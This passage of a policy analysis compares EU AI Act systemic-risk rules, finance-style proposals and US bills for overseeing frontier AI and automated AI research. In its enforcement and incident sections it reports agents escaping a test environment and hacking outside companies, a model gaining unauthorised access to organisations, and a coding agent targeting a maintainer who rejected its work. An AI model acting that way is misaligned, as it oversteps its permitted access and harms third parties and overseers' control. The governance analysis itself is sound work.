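Teasel's developer could ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. This requirement settles whether officials may release a company when only their opinion has changed, a question that divided people over Prudential's release in the United States. A developer who thinks the original decision was wrong should therefore go to court quickly, as it has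 two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Larkspur's developer cannot request reassessment, because Article 52 offers it only for models that the Commission has designated. If newer models become far more capable than Larkspur, the developer would depend on the Commission to reconsider the model's status or raise the threshold.

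### What the developer must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts finished in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

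Developers have the same duties for every model in the class, whether it is slightly over the threshold or was trained with a hundred times more compute, although the Code lets them adapt their safeguards to the risk. The surcharges on global banks, by contrast, rise in steps with a bank's systemic importance.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ operations, but high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models of the day, so the threshold matches the definition less well over time. As leading developers spend more on training, models that passed the threshold a few years ago fall behind the frontier but remain above it. Meanwhile, better methods allow smaller training runs to produce capable models. If these methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take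 about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, a ninth of the threshold. The threshold would have to rise to exclude the outdated models and fall to include the efficient ones, so changing the number cannot solve both problems.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. It can revise the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the threshold is "currently under review", but the official text of July 2026 still has the original figure.

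The larger amendment of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly concerned other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. The main obligations for general-purpose models stayed much the same, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

### The first months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Until then, its AI Office, which supervises these models, depended on cooperation. In the spring, the Commission was trying to get access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a spokesperson said the Commission would, if necessary, make sure it got access once its enforcement powers began. The EU got access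 to Anthropic's most powerful model only after months, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

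The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about two incidents from the summer. One was the OpenAI escape, in which the hacked companies included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office sent the requests because it considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

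The presumption has made the EU process much faster than the US process for designating nonbank companies. MetLife's designation took 17 months, while the AI Office was asking developers about their systemic-risk duties three weeks after it got its powers, without first having to prove that any particular model was dangerous.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to designate models, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. The law allows it to withhold trade secrets from the list, but a model's name is rarely a secret. Without the list, customers and researchers cannot tell which models are subject to the extra duties, or whether a developer has persuaded the Commission to exempt one.

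### What makes a risk "systemic"

In finance, a systemic risk is the danger that an entire system breaks down, usually because one failure causes others. Article 3(65) of the AI Act instead defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale across the "value chain", meaning the products and services that other companies build on the models.

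Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act gets the concept of systemic risk wrong. Research on finance concentrates on how the parts of a system interact, while the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model. If 200 banks used the same ageing model to assess loans and it made the same mistake at all of them, a financial regulator would recognise a common weakness that could hurt the whole banking system. Under the Act, this would probably not count as a systemic risk, because the model is not among the most advanced.

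Under the AI Act's definition, a model can also lose its systemic-risk status just because a competitor's better model means it is no longer among the most advanced, even if as many people depend on it as before. Hacker and colleagues would decide which risks are systemic separately from which developers should have extra duties, whereas the Act combines the two questions. A legislature could then recognize that many models create systemic risks but impose the duties only above a certain size, to spare small companies or save enforcement resources. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act imposes systemic-risk duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology.

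Their criticism is convincing for harms that depend on wide use, such as discrimination or false information. It is weaker for the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model's abilities are a better indicator than its reach for a danger such as biological weapons, because a model that helped a few people make one could cause a catastrophe with very few users and without a chain of failing institutions.

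The word "specific" could still narrow the Act a great deal. Older models can also assist cyberattacks, so that category of risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law most likely requires the risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. Automated AI research should pass this test easily, since older models can do much less of it.

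Companies could also exploit the Act's definition of risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone are not enough to classify a model, because a model with near-perfect safeguards might have them without posing a systemic risk. A designated developer could therefore argue that the Commission must estimate the likelihood of harm, much as MetLife did against the US council. The Commission would be wise to estimate that likelihood in its first designation decision, even if it can give only a wide range.

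### Whether the Act would notice automated research

The compute threshold can alert officials that a powerful model is coming, but it does not measure how the developer will use the model. Hacker and colleagues note that many language models on the market would already exceed 10²⁵ operations. A company could go from automating 50% of its research to 95% using only models above the threshold, and the indicator would not change.

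Annex XIII comes closer. Its criterion on abilities covers the model's autonomy, its scalability, how well it adapts to new tasks and the tools it can use, all of which matter for research. But these are properties of a model, and none of the criteria measures how much of a company's research is done by AI or how fast that research is going. The criteria on reach make designation less likely for a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because such a model has no business users.

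The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying systemic risks, and it requires them to assess loss of control. But developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and the Code does not specify a level of automation that triggers new duties.

The most serious gap concerns models that a company never releases. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service", but its definition of putting into service includes a developer's own use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that the boundary between exempt research and regulated internal use is unclear. If a thousand employees use a model every day to write training code, the company could claim that this is research, and a regulator could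 object that it is ordinary operation.

The wording of the Act favours the company. The "own use" clause concerns AI systems, the finished tools built around models, but the systemic-risk duties apply to the models themselves. The scope clause for models, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions only placing them on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

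Suppose Larkspur's developer, based in California, trains a successor with 10²⁷ operations and uses it only to design the next generation of models. The successor would be a hundred times over the threshold but probably outside the Act. If it then designed a smaller model that the company sold in Europe, the Act would apply to the smaller model but not to the successor. The developer's best argument against regulation is the recital, and the Commission's best reply is that the successor's work is essential to a product the company sells. No court has decided the question.

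A model that the company plans to release is better covered than one it uses only internally. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to have a safety framework before release. But Kwon and Casper point out that developers must provide detailed capability assessments only when they release a model externally, and that high-level policy documents are enough for internal use. Developers must reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but they decide what counts as significant. This discretion matters more for internal models, which engineers can adjust continuously without releasing a new version.

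The investigation of the summer's incidents may clarify whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and lawyers disagree about the answer, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). If the Commission establishes that the Act does cover them, developers will find it harder to treat everything before release as exempt research. But the case concerns agents that attacked outsiders. The Commission would have much less reason to investigate automated research that stayed inside the company and caused no incident.

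The Commission is at least following the automation of AI research, which the AI Office covered in a review of technological developments it presented in November, according to Uuk. But the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

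Such teams could see how much research AI was doing, but they would need a legal basis to act on it. The Commission could add a model's use in AI research to Annex XIII by delegated act, without a new law. It could not use a delegated act to extend the AI Act to models that never reach the market, because only the Parliament and the national governments can change the law's scope.

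## Proposals to apply bank buffers and health alerts to AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for models that a company keeps for its own use, which the EU's AI Act probably does not cover. Mehta starts with these models because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Financial regulators call rules "macro-prudential" when they protect a whole industry from trouble that builds up across many firms, as the countercyclical buffer does.

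Half of the system is a channel for companies, outside testers and government evaluators to warn a government office about dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws such as backdoors. The office would pass each report to specialists who had agreed in advance how to respond. It would also look for problems shared by several companies, such as a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked on two companies' models in the same reporting period. No company could see these shared problems in its own records. Mehta concedes that the data for measuring how AI companies are connected do not exist yet, and that banking needed decades of reporting to produce comparable data.

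The other half of the system uses three scores to limit what a company may do with a model.

### Scoring a research agent

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach. *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1. A model with an *A* of 1 is as autonomous as the most autonomous system in the industry. A model with an *R* of 1 could affect as many users and connected systems as the most widely deployed model. A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta would set a minimum *R* for highly capable models.

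His worked example is Model X, an invented agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (*C*) | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | None | The company disclosed it |
| Autonomy (*A*) | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 | Many tools, a lasting memory and long tasks, but no right to deploy code by itself |
| Reach (*R*) | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 | Internal use only, but the agent writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems |

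The best estimates give 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵. Mehta instead uses the upper end of each range, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only on Mehta's cautious figure. A company that reveals less gets a higher score because the ranges are wider.

Mehta attributes the result to the company's partial disclosure of the tools that Model X can use. But even with full disclosure, which would fix *A* at 0.70 and leave *R* at 0.25, the score would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, still in the strictest tier. To leave that tier, the company would have to narrow the range for reach, and it may not know how far a fault in its pipeline could spread. The rule therefore penalises companies that are honestly uncertain as well as those that withhold information.

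The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. It gives less weight to hours from testers who depend on the company or have limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
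| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Models in the strictest tier need 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The company could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or with 412 hours from the national institute if it gave the institute full access. The weighting gives companies a reason to let independent testers in.

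The third score, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Model X reliably refuses harmful requests in fixed tests but does worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. It scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75 for its tier.

The three results require the company to restrict the agent's network access and stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit. The company may not add users or tools, and no one may reconsider the tier before an independent evaluation. Every threshold in the example is a placeholder that a pilot would have to replace.

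Companies would have an incentive to choose flattering values for *A* and *R*, as banks have done with their own risk models. The Basel rules limit the benefit of doing this by requiring a bank to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that a standard method would give. If the standard figure for Aldmoor were €800 billion and its own models gave €500 billion, it would have to use €580 billion. Mehta proposes publishing standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, making companies disclose both their own score and the standard one, and letting outsiders audit the difference.

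### When the whole industry speeds up

The Capability Surge Index replaces the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the leading companies' models has been rising, with test results for dangerous capabilities and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents as faster supplementary inputs. Controls would tighten during a surge and relax when progress slowed. As with the bank buffer, officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it. Mehta gives no formula for converting the index into stricter controls, whereas the Basel formula gives a definite rate for every gap.

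Unlike the bank version, the index can miss an industry-wide increase, because *A* and *R* compare each model with the industry's leaders. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, every *A* would stay the same, and the index would rise only if the models also used more compute. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and it is one for deciding which models need the most attention. But it is a serious weakness for detecting a surge, which would depend mostly on the two supplementary inputs. A fixed scale for autonomy would solve much of this problem.

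The index also has no trend to subtract. If the combined score grew by 50% every quarter, it would be about five times as high after a year, but the index would not change. If growth then slowed to 30% a quarter, officials might relax the controls while the score was still almost tripling every year. A slower rise in danger is a poor reason to relax controls, though Mehta may be right to argue that rules that visibly relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

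If a model crossed a threshold that officials had announced in advance for a dangerous capability, some controls on it would tighten immediately, regardless of the index. Regulators do the opposite with the bank buffer, raising it slowly and cutting it immediately. The difference makes sense because a company can disconnect a model much faster than a bank can raise capital.

Mehta also proposes a class of Systemically Important AI Institutions, modelled on the list of global banks. It would cover companies whose failure would endanger the wider AI industry because of their capabilities, concentration of compute or links to other businesses. Requirements would depend on the whole company's footprint. But Mehta gives no indicators, weights or cut-off score, so the class resembles the US council's power over nonbanks more than the bank list, and a company could make MetLife's arguments against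 its designation. The proposal allows for judicial review, and the whole regime would lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

### Whether the comparison with banks holds

Mehta names four differences between AI and banking. AI companies have no balance sheet of capabilities that an auditor could check. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk by trading its shares and debt, but no market does this for the risk from AI companies. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to think. And if the safeguards fail, nobody can step in as a central bank does when it lends to banks in a panic.

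He also anticipates the objection that, because of these differences, his ratios and tiers would only look rigorous and would give false assurance. He replies that he copies the function of each Basel tool but not its details, and that a pilot would test and correct the scores.

The reply is only partly convincing. A pilot could show whether different evaluators give a model the same score. The exercises he proposes would simulate a theft or a surge and measure how quickly people sorted the reports and acted on them. Neither could show that a high ECAR predicts harm. The Basel Committee could check the credit-to-GDP gap against 24 past banking crises, but there is no similar list of AI disasters.

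The tools also lose some of their functions when applied to AI. A bank's capital absorbs losses after something has gone wrong, which network restrictions and audits do not do. Mehta's version of the countercyclical buffer might slow a surge, but it has no equivalent of releasing the buffer in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. His scores are easier to defend as a way to decide which models inspectors should look at first, because that requires only a rough ranking.

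### An always-notify list for AI incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) instead uses public health as a model for deciding when an AI incident should lead to an international response. It adopts the idea from the WHO's rules that some events must be reported before anyone has confirmed serious harm. In their proposal, assessors apply eight criteria in order.

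| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, discard it. |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? If so, discard it. |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once. |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
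| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to work together? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? If so, send an alert. |

Except under the third criterion, an incident normally must both cause severe harm and spread across borders to be escalated. An alert is a milder outcome that leads to shared information or help. Gomez and colleagues then applied their criteria to ten incidents, asking at which step and on what evidence the criteria would have led to a response.

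| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese state-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
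| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military AI targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as the espionage. Grouping related incidents also helped, because no single Grok image would have caused an escalation, even though users made about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues took the idea of grouping from the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

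The test is weaker evidence than its neat results suggest. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They also report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the method has no rule for adding these scores up. Two of the five escalations therefore seem to rest on judgement, although the criteria call for a level 4.

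The always-notify list is also harder to apply to AI than to disease, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox but no test shows whether a developer has "lost control". The coding agent acted against a person on its own, but this led only to an alert. The ricin plot was never checked against the list, because the cause must be established first and nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In an emergency, it would be safer to check the list first and investigate the cause afterwards.

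Even so, the list would fix a fault in current law. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires actual harm. A developer can detect the theft but usually can't see what the thief does next, so by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain it. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them, so a reporting duty for developers would not have been enough.

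### Harm without an incident

The exercise's most useful finding concerns what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", which are continuous harms, each usually minor, that affect many people and have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because this harm occurs in many countries every week, it always meets the criteria for international spread. Treating it as a permanent emergency would make the alarm meaningless, as has arguably happened with polio, but not treating it as one would mean ignoring a serious problem.

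Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring for changes instead of individual events. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously and report any sudden jump or sustained rise above the normal level. Each developer currently uses its own definitions and publishes occasional snapshots, so there is no common baseline.

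The choice of baseline matters as much as the tolerance. If companies had to report only rises of more than 20% on the previous quarter, the share of users at risk could grow by 15% every quarter and triple in two years without triggering a report. The trend in British credit hid part of a boom in the same way. Comparing each quarter with a fixed starting year would avoid this, though someone would have to decide when the starting year was out of date.

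The automation of AI research is a standing condition. AI's share of the work can rise every month without an accident, a leak or anything else that would start an incident report. Gomez and colleagues do not discuss this case. They considered making a system's level of autonomy a separate criterion but left it out because they thought the loss-of-control criterion covered the cases that matter.

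Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also draw on public health and finance in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, using studies of COVID-19 and the 2007–08 financial crisis. They think binding international rules may become possible only after an AI crisis. They recommend preparing for one by giving national AI safety institutes formal crisis powers and defining the conditions that activate them. This would help with a sudden disaster but not with a slow change that nobody recognises as a crisis.

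### Choosing companies by size

A simpler lesson from finance is to regulate large companies and let the details of their products change. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare banks with drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug does not become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an AI developer more like a bank, because many of its risks come from its security, its staff and the way its models interact.

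Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year or plans to this year. They leave open what the company would then have to do, which could range from publishing basic safety information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on the faults of compute thresholds, including problems that automated research raises. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the law covers the new model because a covered one helped to create it, and whether the answer changes if people contributed half of the idea or if the new model then designs a third. A spending trigger avoids these questions because the company is covered whichever model it uses. They also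 warn that automated research could reduce the compute that a powerful model needs, which would make compute a worse indicator.

They also reject triggers based directly on dangerous abilities, since a company could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities. Mehta's immediate controls have this problem, although his system partly offsets it by treating untested models more strictly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the law. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only big spenders will miss many of the people who could misuse them. They admit that they have no very good solution to the second.

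The US council had to argue that each company was dangerous, whereas the proposed spending threshold requires only a look at the accounts, so a company would have much less to dispute. The scoring of global banks has the same advantage. The council's empty list is therefore weaker evidence against the proposal than it might seem, even though the council also regulated companies and failed in the insurance industry, one of the proposal's two main examples.

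SB 53 already puts part of the idea into law. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described combining model and company criteria in this way as a possible intermediate step.

### A FINRA for AI

The idea from finance that came closest to adoption in 2026 was a self-regulatory body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In April, Thomas (2026) proposed adapting this model to AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, and in June Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper.

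In July, Google DeepMind head Hassabis took up the idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The paper proposes a new body that would set benchmarks and update them perhaps every quarter. Any model that passed them would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". These labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the testing before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, but Hassabis does not specify what would make one necessary. He mentions self-improving AI only as a future danger.

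Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, and one that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Within days of the essay, the Trump administration was considering its own independent regulator (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

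*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a FINRA-style regulator that any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Officials could also designate companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. A government supervisor would control the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favour. Independent board members would outnumber those from the industry. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass safety tests, since a review before release would miss them. Thomas considered committees like the US financial council as a possible supervisor but rejected them as cumbersome.

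His main argument is that a private body could pay a good AI engineer's salary, which he puts at about $1 million a year, while Congress does not let agencies pay that much. If the body was slow to write a rule, the supervisor could set a deadline and then write the rule itself.

Critics draw different lessons from the same financial history. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recall that companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which undermined public trust in the ratings in 2008. They would keep industry money away from the people who define "safe" and require any funding agreement to guarantee access to models, including unreleased ones. In a Roosevelt Institute essay, Steele (2026) accepts self-regulation only as part of a larger public system.

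The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the opposite concern. Stock exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, but Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps, and federal control has grown since. Courts also limit how much power a private body may use without government review. When a brokerage called Alpine sued FINRA, an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block a product worth billions would face the same limit, and the reviews and appeals needed to make it lawful would make it much slower.

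This looks like the hardest problem for the FINRA model, because speed is one of its main attractions. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for government review and a rule on whether a company may use a model during an appeal with interim safeguards in place. Both would be useful under any of the designs. Cato would also split the work among specialised bodies for risks such as cyberattacks and biology. Automated research belongs to neither field, so it could easily end up with no body responsible for it.

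### What exists so far

The administration drafted and internally circulated an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. No such body appears to be operating as of early December 2026. None of the proposals sets a threshold for the automation of AI research.

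| Proposal | Model | Progress | Treatment of automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta's scores | Basel rules | On paper, with an invented example | The example is a research agent, but no score measures automation |
| Eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues | WHO reporting list, EU financial rules | Tried on paper against ten incidents | Not mentioned |
| Spending trigger of Ball and Ramakrishnan | Bank and insurance supervision | On paper; California has a mixed version based on revenue and compute | A reason to distrust compute thresholds |
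| Hassabis's standards body | FINRA | On paper | Self-improving AI as a future risk |
| Thomas's self-regulatory body | FINRA | On paper | Not mentioned, but internal models are covered |

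## How each design would handle rising automation of AI research

AI companies wrote the first thresholds for automated research into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two. A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reached the "Critical" level if it could do AI research without people. One sign of that would be progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in mid-2025, set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher and another at a model that could bring about roughly two years of ordinary progress in one year. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used a doubling of the 2020–24 rate of progress as an example of its threshold.

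Under all three policies, insiders decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and outsiders had no way to contest the decision. The decision also depends on the measure used. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic comes close to the thresholds defined by both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its range is too wide to show whether either threshold has been crossed. A company can also rewrite a threshold that its models are approaching.

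In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor without people, but might soon be able to. Both statements can be true, because "recursive self-improvement" covers everything from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that designs each new generation alone.

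### A waiting period instead of a threshold

Amodei (2026) proposes a "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that does not require measuring automation. A company with a frontier model that had significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen this period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

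An inspector could check whether a company observed a waiting period by looking at its records of when training ended and how the model was used afterward. Someone would still have to judge which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could release many small improvements to its own staff, none of them significant alone.

The wait also delays automated research without stopping it, because the company can keep using its previous model. At METR's current doubling time, a 14-day wait for the newest models would make the time horizon of the AI doing the research about 8% shorter than otherwise, and a 90-day wait would make it 43% shorter.

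Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, the six waits would delay that point by 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Häggström's arithmetic is a fair criticism of a 14-day wait, but it matters less for a law that lets an agency extend the wait. Officials would then face the hard decision of when to extend it, for which they would again need indicators.

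### What would switch on the US proposals

Several proposals would give the US government a say, but none is law, and any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of its three AI bills.

| Proposal | What switches it on | Who decides | Link to automated research |
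|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Duties: training compute, spending and revenue. Emergency orders: imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, for emergency orders | No specific trigger, but orders can cover internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | None in its main trigger |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | CAISI sets requirements; the Commerce Secretary can block a model | CAISI could limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |
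| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass casualties or of over $1 billion in damage | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Separate provisions on automated research |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable frontier model | An agency could lengthen the period | Keeps the model out of research on its successors |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, places basic duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Heavier duties begin at $1 billion of AI development spending over three years plus $50 million in revenue, and the heaviest begin at $10 billion in spending plus $5 billion in revenue. The June discussion draft used revenue alone, with a cutoff of $500 million, according to the office's summary of that draft. The change matters for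 automated research because a company that keeps its best models for its own researchers may spend heavily long before it sells much.

The emergency power in the July version has a much higher threshold. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, act criminally without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A company could therefore automate all its research without triggering this power.

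Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with the other two main bills. A trigger based on release comes too late to address rising automation of AI research, because a company can use a model for months to design its successor before any customer has access to the first model.

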